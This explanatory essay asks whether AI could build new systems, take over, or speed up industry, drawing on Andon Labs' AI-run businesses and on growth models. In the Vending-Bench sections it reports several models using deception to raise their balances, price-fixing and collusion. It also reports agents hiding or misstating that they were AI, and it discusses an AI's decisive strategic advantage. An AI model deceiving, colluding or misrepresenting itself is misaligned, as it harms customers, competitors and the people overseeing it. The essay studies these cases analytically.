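Byrnes defines a decisive strategic advantage as an AI's ability to crush or co-opt all competition without anyone's help, whether or not it chooses to use that ability. The builders' history gives no support to the inference people sometimes make that an AI able to build a successful business could also take over the world. Boulton and Watt made only about a quarter of the steam engines built in Britain during their partnership, and Edison lost control of his company ten years after Pearl Street opened.

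Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if success depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks out, if firms need supplies from one another, if they share technical standards, or if governments act against monopolies. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry produced less lopsided results than some earlier changes, such as the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all the others.

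Putting an invention into use tends to reveal how it works. Customers can take the product apart, suppliers learn what it is made of, and rivals can hire the staff, as foreign agents tried to do with Boulton's fitters. UberTool would avoid this by keeping its best tools to itself, but then nobody else would use them. To spread its inventions, an AI would have to give up some of the secrecy that a decisive lead requires.

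How much a leak matters depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every two years, a rival who is one year behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same rival has about one four-thousandth. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and people like Byrnes is about which rate is closer to the truth.

Byrnes expects something like the second. He thinks that once his new kind of AI does anything impressive, it may take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in AI 2027, a well-known scenario based on language models. Such an AI would suddenly find a huge number of unexploited opportunities, from profitable businesses to poorly protected computers. Byrnes doubts that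 spreading weaker AIs around the world first would help, because the stronger one could outbid or overpower them when it arrived.

This route to dominance skips the five steps. Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear before its developers have put that kind of AI to any practical use, so it would have no record as a system-builder. His case depends mostly on the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. The human brain is good evidence that a powerful learning method exists, but much weaker evidence of how long researchers would need to get from a promising version to a superintelligent one.

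## What have AI agents managed when given a real business to run?

Since 2025, Andon Labs, a small San Francisco company that tests the safety of AI systems, has put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. The agents found staff, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers. The company says leading models could run an office vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. The shop and the café were still losing money in September 2026, even though people had signed the leases and corrected some of the agents' mistakes.

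### Vending-Bench, a simulated business

Andon Labs began developing a simulation called Vending-Bench in late 2024. At the time, the company tested AI systems only for dangerous abilities. It wanted to know whether an AI could make money by running a business, because an AI with harmful goals could use the profits to pay for them. The company says in a statement translated in *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* that a vending machine was the simplest business it could think of.

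The agent runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes tens of thousands of steps. The first models got stuck in loops. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of them, emailed the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the company's human baseline.

The second version of the simulation is harder. Its additions include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The score is the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000, well above what the leading models first made. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then beat both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

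The best score has kept rising, but not every new model improves on the last. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than earlier models but behaved better. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, had used deception to increase their balances, and Anthropic changed its training methods in response. Andon Labs found no such deception in Opus 4.8, though the model still fixed prices. Some of the earlier high scores may therefore have depended on conduct that would get a real company taken to court.

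In a test reported in August 2026, three models ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. (The $63,000 estimate is for a machine without these rivals, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

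### Project Vend, the office shop

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic put a vending machine run by an AI agent, Claudius, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Claudius sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. The agent lost money at first. Anthropic's staff talked it into steep discounts, and it turned down good deals. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

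Andon Labs says that by late 2025, leading models could run the vending machine profitably. Making a profit was easier because there were no shop assistants to pay.

A similar trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in December 2025, went badly. One agent ran a kiosk in the newspaper's office and a second acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock. Real companies deal with both ordinary customers and people who set out to cheat them, and a business that survives the first group may still fail with the second.

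Agents have also bargained on behalf of people. In a marketplace Anthropic ran in April 2026, Claude agents negotiating for 69 of the company's employees completed 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total. Anthropic ran four versions in parallel, and prices differed clearly between them, but the employees couldn't tell the difference.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna used email, a phone line and security cameras, and sent the staff instructions on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The shop opened in April 2026.

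Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and set the opening hours. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked that Luna's camera was off, it replied that it was an AI and had no face.

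Thirteen days after the shop opened, the agent Luna said in a statement, *On Running a Real Business*, that the shop had a book club and agreements to sell local artists' work. Luna conceded that curiosity about AI would not sustain the shop for three years.

Visitors found the stock puzzling. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, mentions four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Nothing had a price tag. According to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), staff didn't know the prices either, so customers had to ask Luna over a telephone at the counter. Five months after the shop opened, an SFGate reporter used that telephone to ask for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna answered that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

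### What the shop cost

Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to the German retail news site etailment, which put revenue at about $20,000 and AI costs at about $20,000.

The published figures don't make clear which costs come out of the $100,000. We can still estimate the shop's full cost by adding five months' rent and a guess at the wages. For the table, we assumed two full-time clerks at $20 an hour for 22 weeks.

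| First five months | Amount | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $20,000 | Reported |
| Rent | $37,500 | Five months at $7,500 |
| AI | $20,000 | Reported |
| Wages | $35,200 | Assumed |
| Loss before paying for stock or decoration | $72,700 | Calculated |

If the shop's revenue went into Luna's account, Luna spent about $60,000 in that time. Rent and the assumed wages alone come to $72,700, so unless the clerks worked much less than full time, Andon Labs must have paid some of that from other funds. The AI bill probably isn't in the budget either, since etailment describes it as money Andon Labs has to pay Anthropic. The experiment has therefore lost more than the fall from $100,000 to $60,000 suggests.

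Revenue of $20,000 over five months is about $133 a day. In April Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. If that meant sales, the figure looks too low. Sales of $500 a day come to $15,000 a month, and rent and the assumed wages would take more than $14,000 of that, leaving less than $1,000 to pay for the goods.

The shop's AI bill of $4,000 a month was probably less than a human manager would cost in San Francisco. But it was about as much as the shop took in, though SFGate's reporter put revenue far below that.

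### The Stockholm café

In mid-April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs signed the lease and gave Mona $21,000. Mona sent the baristas instructions on Slack.

Mona was good at setting up the business. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

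Mona was worse at buying supplies. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

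The headlines about the café conflict more than the figures do.

| Source | Account of the café |
| --- | --- |
| Company announcement, undated | 44,000 kronor in sales, or between $4,000 and $5,000 |
| Landymore, 12 May | $5,700 in sales and more than $16,000 spent |
| PYMNTS, 15 May | A favourable report on the first two weeks |

Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* gives the first figure and also mentions an event on which Mona lost money for publicity. The third row comes from PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The two sales figures are consistent if the lower one is earlier. The café had brisk early sales for a new business, but it spent nearly three times what it sold. Andon Labs hoped this was mostly due to setup costs, which is plausible for the first month, but the café was still losing money in September.

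### Pion, a platform for other people's companies

On 14 September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, the software it uses to run its own businesses. The owner sets a general direction. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a supervising agent called Andonos keeps the other agents following that direction and reports to the owner. The agents can use email, a phone, a browser, a bank account and a secure computer.

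Pion already runs Andon Labs' vending machines, shop, café and radio stations, and the same article reports that the projects on it still lose money. That is hard to reconcile with the profitable office machine, unless the reported loss is for all the projects combined.

Andon Labs offers Pion as a research preview with a waiting list and gives some teams grants to try it. By early October it had been available for only about three weeks, too short to judge how outside businesses would do. Pion could become better evidence than the company's own shops if its users publish full accounts, including those of businesses that fail.

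### What the agents did and what they relied on

| Part of the checklist | What the agents did | What people and other firms supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | Spent the budget, and Luna applied for a loan | Andon Labs provided the starting money |
| Manufacture | Ordered the stock | Wholesalers, Amazon and local artists supplied it |
| Infrastructure | Mona arranged electricity, internet and a seating permit | Landlords provided the buildings, and Andon Labs signed both leases and got the San Francisco permits |
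| Marketing | Set prices, designed a brand and held events | Clerks and baristas served customers, and newspapers gave free publicity |

The agents achieved the most in marketing and the least in finance. Mediafax's *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin* reports that a lender approved Luna's loan, but bzh.life mentions only the application. Even an approved loan would show little about Luna's ability to raise money if the lender relied on Andon Labs to repay it. Boulton had to persuade people to risk money on an engine, whereas Luna started with $100,000 and a lease.

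Andon Labs also bears the legal risk. It employs the San Francisco clerks itself, guarantees their pay and handles personnel matters. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages. They have stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

It is also unclear how much of the daily management Luna does. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna as in charge of hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while the clerks greet customers and fill shelves. But one clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop unattended. In photographs of the floor, Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster, and it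 kept asking him to pick it up. He still called Luna a decent manager, especially when staff needed time off.

### Forgetting, overbuying and avoiding conflict

Luna's first dismissal of a worker, in August 2026, shows two of the agents' recurrent faults. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended firing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

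Luna tolerated the problem for months, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Stan reports that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training, whereas etailment reports 27 late arrivals without a warning.

Forgetting also helps to explain the strange purchases. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks that once an old order dropped out of Mona's window, Mona forgot placing it. More storage alone would not fix this, because Luna still had its attendance policy and found it when told to look, but had not noticed that it needed to look.

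Mona's order of 120 eggs was a different kind of mistake, because the café could not cook them. System-builders make such purchasing decisions constantly, and Edison's staff could test a part in the laboratory before ordering thousands. An agent could avoid many such mistakes by asking the baristas first, which would take almost no time.

The leniency may be harder to correct without creating a new problem. Lukas Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. An owner who chose such a model for its profits might get a manager that treated staff badly or fixed prices.

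### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, equal to two working days, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

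Building a system takes years. Edison's four years on Pearl Street, counted as 8,000 working hours for one person, are 500 times as long as 16 hours, or about nine doublings. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure, requiring an 80 per cent success rate. Nine doublings would take three years at that rate, or a little over five at the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025.

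This calculation is only a rough guide. It extends the trend far beyond what METR can measure, and METR's tasks are mostly self-contained computer work with a clear endpoint. Edison also had a large staff working at the same time, and he had to wait for the ground to thaw.

A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low when every task in a chain has to succeed, since an agent would complete ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that noticed its failures and tried again would do much better, which is why it matters that Luna overlooked its own policy for months, even though the mistake itself was small. Each of Luna's jobs took minutes or hours, but the hard part was connecting them over several months.

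### How good is the evidence?

Nearly all the evidence comes from one company, Andon Labs, which reports on its own experiments. Its page on the website of its investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the company's AI-run shop except marketing. The founders reply that they don't want a chain of AI-run shops and are trying to measure what AI can do before others deploy it.

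Andon Labs has been open about its losses, and reporters have confirmed the odd stock and the empty shop for themselves. Funny mistakes also bring publicity, so a company seeking attention has little reason to hide them. The claim about the profitable office machine deserves more caution because it comes from the company and flatters the product.

The shop's losses don't show that an AI manages worse than a person. Many new shops lose money in their first five months, and nobody ran a similar shop nearby with a human manager and the same $100,000. A good manager might also have chosen cheaper premises, but Andon Labs signed the lease before Luna could decide. On the other hand, press coverage made Luna's results look better by bringing in customers that an ordinary gift shop would not have had.

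The results may also go out of date quickly. Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, when Claude Opus 5 was already competing in the simulation. Andon Labs says both the shop and the café improved as it introduced new models. Better models could well avoid the forgetting and the worst purchases within a year or two.

Even a profitable Andon Market would be weak evidence about whether an AI could build a missing system, though. Shops and cafés are among the oldest kinds of business, so landlords, wholesalers, card payments and customers who knew how to shop were already in place. These trials test an AI's ability to coordinate, which it would need to get its own inventions into use, but they hardly test its ability to create missing complements.

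### What a real test would look like

A proper test would give an agent a sound invention to introduce in a place that lacks the other things it needs to work. The invention could, for example, be a new reusable takeaway box in a town with no system for reusing containers. The scheme would need a supply of boxes, a washing plant, return points and enough participating cafés, and none of these is much use without the others. Checking the box and the likely demand beforehand would help researchers tell whether a failure was due to the agent or the product.

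The agent should start with a small planning budget and raise the rest of its money from lenders and investors unconnected to its developer. Nobody should secretly guarantee its debts. A human owner would still have to sign contracts and take legal responsibility, but should record every intervention, including how long it took and what would probably have happened without it. The accounts should include the cost of running the AI and the owner's time, and an independent auditor should publish them.

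Human teams should attempt the same task with the same money in similar towns. Otherwise nobody could tell whether an agent did badly because it managed poorly or because the market was difficult. Some of the human teams should use AI as a tool, because the realistic alternative to putting an agent in charge is a company run by people with AI assistance.

One venture would not be enough to test an agent. If an agent had a 5 per cent chance of success each time, ten attempts would all fail about 60 per cent of the time. Researchers would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If the success rate were 20 per cent, they would need 14. They should register every attempt before it starts, so that the failures stay on record.

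The test would also have to last for years, or at least until customers were using the whole system and paying enough to cover its costs. Researchers could still learn something useful within a few months, such as whether independent lenders would back the plan and whether several suppliers would commit before the others were ready. If the agent changed to a newer model during the trial, the researchers should record when, so that they could tell which model did which work.

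## How fast could an AI build factories and infrastructure?

Edison took four years to open Pearl Street, and Watt started his first engine for a customer eleven years after having the idea. Thinking took up only part of that time, so an AI would also have to speed up the physical work to finish such projects many times sooner. Some forecasters expect AI to do this, with the number of robot factories doubling about once a year. But many growth economists think a few tasks that are hard to speed up would slow down everything else.

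### Speeding up half of a project

Amdahl's law can be rearranged to give the speed-up of a whole project when a share *f* of the work goes *s* times faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes four years, and half of that is design and organisation. If an AI does that half 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. The AI finishes two years of design and organisation in about a week, but the project still takes just over two years.

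Nobody recorded how much of Edison's four years went to thinking, but laying the mains alone took about eleven months. Much of his research was physical too. Upton expected a lamp to last 600 hours, and checking that takes 25 days of continuous burning, regardless of the researcher's intelligence. The staff could test many lamps at once, but that would not produce the first result any sooner.

The total falls much further if AI also speeds up the physical work. For the table, suppose the other two years consist of 18 months of making and building, and six months of waiting for permits, test results and customers.

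| What AI speeds up | Design | Building | Waiting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Design, 100 times | 0.2 | 18 | 6 | 24.2 |
| Design, 100 times, and building, twice | 0.2 | 9 | 6 | 15.2 |
| Design, 100 times, and building, 10 times | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 8.0 |

In the last row, waiting takes up three quarters of the project, so even faster building would achieve little.

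### Better direction for human workers

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, describes how AI might speed up physical work in three stages. In the first, people still do the manual work but AI directs it. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them as they work, improves the factory's methods and coordinates large projects.

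Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold, once. It multiplies three factors:

- More productive workers, about 2 times. Studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run firms, about 3 times, which is roughly the gap between top firms and the average.
- More manual workers, about 2 times, as people whose office jobs AI has taken move into physical work.

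The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to ten. Even ten is probably too high, because top firms may do well partly by hiring the best workers, in which case multiplying the two factors counts the same gain twice. Ten times the output also doesn't mean that each project takes a tenth of the time, because a more productive workforce still has to wait for concrete to set.

Andon Labs' shop and café suggest that current AI managers are far from this.

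### Robots that build more robots

In Forethought's second stage, robots replace the manual workers, and robot factories make the parts for more robot factories. The factories together could copy themselves, though no single robot would. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year with today's machinery and plentiful AI to run it.

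The first method estimates how quickly factories produce their own value in new goods. American manufacturers own about $2 of buildings and machines for every $1 of value they add in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought adjusts this upward because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour. It also adjusts downward because automated factories could run day and night, and better management might double or quadruple their output. Its final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

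The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive does $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot costing $100,000 pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, when a factory normally takes one or two years. Forethought lengthens the estimate to allow for this, then shortens it because AI would replace paid designers and managers, and again gets about a year. It trusts this method less. Its appendix also gives the initial doubling time as "a few years", which is noticeably longer than the main text's estimate.

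Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gets a similar answer from better data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because there aren't enough workers to staff them. If robots could staff them, owners could reinvest almost everything. Binder calculates that output would then double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If owners reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months.

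These rates describe an economy that has already automated. Binder also models the transition from today's economy, which has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. In this model, total production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Meanwhile, investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods become more expensive. An AI that wanted to build a factory in those years might find the things it needed harder to buy than they are now.

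Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper. From how much cheaper other products get as firms make more of them, Forethought concludes that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, starting at one a year. The first three take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so the number grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years. The same increase would take about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and seven years if it doubled after every five.

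The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things from tiny parts. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, so Forethought uses animals to guess at a limit on how fast such machines could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes. These comparisons prove that some physical things can copy themselves quickly, but organisms don't need heavy industry such as steelworks to reproduce. Forethought also extends its cost trends until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the earth. The fastest trend gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is a good reason not to trust such trends that far.

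### Working out how hard something is to build

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues more generally that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely work out how difficult a particular technology would be to develop. It cites a prediction by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that superhuman AIs would probably produce molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly, but it is less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such technologies.

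It proposes a three-step method. Researchers would first define one technology precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself from local materials. They would then state their assumptions about the AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control. Finally, they would estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need.

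One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI answers that an estimate for weaker AI is still useful, because if a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something in three years, smarter ones could do it at least as fast. It responds to the objection that engineering on paper has a poor record by citing successes, though it admits that it picked examples to suit its case. One is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuel could send a rocket into space. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, so a correct design on paper can still be decades away from a working machine. The stated assumptions about AI labour are meant to help shorten that delay.

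### A solar power system that pays for itself in days

Epoch AI could think of only one public example of its method, Binder's design for a solar power system. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, he starts from the energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy running on such panels can't keep growing faster than the panels can generate the energy needed to make their replacements.

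Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs one to last a single year. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel soon accounts for a tiny share of the total, so durability is largely wasted. His panels are thin films with only light protection, and he adds wires and storage for the night.

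The table shows the version that sends power 1,000 km and includes storage.

| What Binder counts | Shortest doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Energy to make the panels, wires and storage | 7 days |
| The time that materials spend in processing as well | 9 days |
| Also the factories and machines, and the time to build them | 16 days |

The payback time in the first row is about ten days, but the system doubles in seven because new panels start contributing before the old ones reach payback. With delays of up to twelve days at every transport step, the doubling time stays under about a month in all four versions of the design.

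Binder assumes plentiful robot labour and perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short at around 100 terawatts. A system producing the roughly 18 terawatts the world now uses would reach that limit in two and a half doublings, or about 40 days. He suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium.

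In Binder's model of an automated economy using present technology, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate by only about 30 per cent, because machine tools and steel become the next bottleneck. He thinks robots and computer chips could be even harder to produce quickly because their supply chains are longer.

### When one essential task stays slow

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) make a general version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They suggest that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that as farms and factories became more productive, their goods became cheaper and took up a smaller share of the economy. Spending shifted towards services that were hard to speed up, and these services then limited how fast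 the whole economy could grow.

The 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, describes an imaginary economy that produces only articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size. As in the four-year project, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. The essay applies the same argument to research. An AI that reads every paper in a field still has to wait for someone to put fluids into test tubes before it can read new results.

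Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". In their study of American industry, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing the same kind of task, so automation raises growth by shifting more tasks to machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they find output about 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth that might become visible only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard Jones speak. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. At 13 per cent an economy doubles in under six years, and at 30 per cent in under three.

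In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption that every essential task can be automated. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that simple physical skills are often harder for machines than difficult calculations.) If a single essential physical task is impossible to automate, people remain necessary even with unlimited computing power. If computing power is limited, people also remain necessary when automating the task is too expensive.

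Binder replies that displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks. If humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. This is a good answer if the last task is easy to learn, such as fitting cables, but a weaker one if the task needs years of training or if what remains is waiting, because extra workers can't shorten a 600-hour test.

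### Feedback between research and output

In many economic growth models, new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask whether automation could overcome this. Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive, as better chips can help people who write software. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

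A simplified example shows why the balance between research difficulty and research capacity matters. Suppose a technology takes 12 months to double in quality, and each doubling makes the next one twice as hard. If each doubling also increases research capacity 2.5 times, the next takes 2/2.5, or 0.8 times, as long. The doublings then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into five years. If each doubling increases capacity only 1.6 times, the next takes 25 per cent longer and progress slows.

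Mathematicians call the first result a singularity. Nothing physical can double an infinite number of times in five years, so in practice growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years. The 5 per cent is a modest assumption, but automating all software research is a large one.

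They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. So their disagreement with economists such as Jones and Tonetti is partly about timing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks growth will accelerate only when AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, and he expects that to delay the large gains.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that adding AI researchers may speed up progress less than it does in simple models. Many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished, and a thousand researchers waiting for the same result don't get it any sooner than one would.

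### Robots and laboratories now

Robots have improved since 2023, when The Gradient described them as lagging far behind language models. Binder reports that language models now operate robot arms and fly drones, and that robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Industrial arms have been strong and precise for more than fifty years, but they could not see or plan, so engineers had to program each movement at great expense. He concludes that hardware isn't the obstacle. An AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would already have the spatial reasoning needed to control a machine.

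Prices support his view. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it did only a tenth as much useful work as that person, it would take more than a year. A demonstration of a robot folding laundry is weak evidence about which figure is closer, because a factory robot must succeed thousands of times in a row. Binder says that current AI is not close to matching human ability in every area, and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job.

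In an automated laboratory, robots handle the samples and software chooses the next experiment. As with other partly automated work, the steps that automation doesn't speed up limit the time saved. Suppose an experiment needs one day of preparation and six days for cells to grow. A robot that prepares the samples in an hour cuts the total from seven days to about six. The laboratory could benefit more from running hundreds of experiments at once if they are independent, but this helps much less if each experiment depends on the last.

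### What the disagreement depends on

The optimists assume an AI able to do office work will soon be able to do nearly all physical work. Binder gives reasons for this, but Forethought expects physical tasks to come later, partly because there is much less data on how people do them. If the gap between office work and physical work is one year, Binder's yearly doublings could follow soon after the first human-level AI, but if it is twenty years, an AI would spend that time designing things for people to build at roughly human speed.

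They also assume that owners will be free to build. Binder argues that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to another state nearby. That may be true of a steelworks, but a railway, a power line or a hospital has to go where its users are. Edison, for example, could light Wall Street only by digging up the streets around it. Local people can refuse or delay such projects.

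Binder's fastest-growing economy also doesn't have to find many customers. It consists mostly of machines, materials and energy, and it mainly produces more of them. An AI could therefore help industry grow extraordinarily fast even if households were slow to adopt its inventions. Binder's figures are strong evidence that factories could multiply quickly if robots could run them, but they are little help in predicting whether the public would want a particular new product.

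Several observations over the next few years would favour one side or the other:

- The time it takes the world's robots to double. A fall from six years to two would suggest that robot production had begun to feed on itself, especially if the hours of human labour in each robot were also falling.
- The time from the decision to build an ordinary factory to its first product. If AI planning cuts it by only a few weeks, the limiting-task argument is correct for now. If ordinary factories regularly open within six months, it is in trouble.
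- Pay for the manual jobs that remain. A steep rise in electricians' wages while most other work got cheaper would show that a weak link was holding up the rest, and how quickly new workers moved into the trade would test Binder's reply.
- Estimates for one technology from people who disagree. If a sceptic and an optimist both applied Epoch AI's method to the same chip factory, with the same assumptions about AI, they would find out whether they disagreed about the machines or about the time needed to build the factory.
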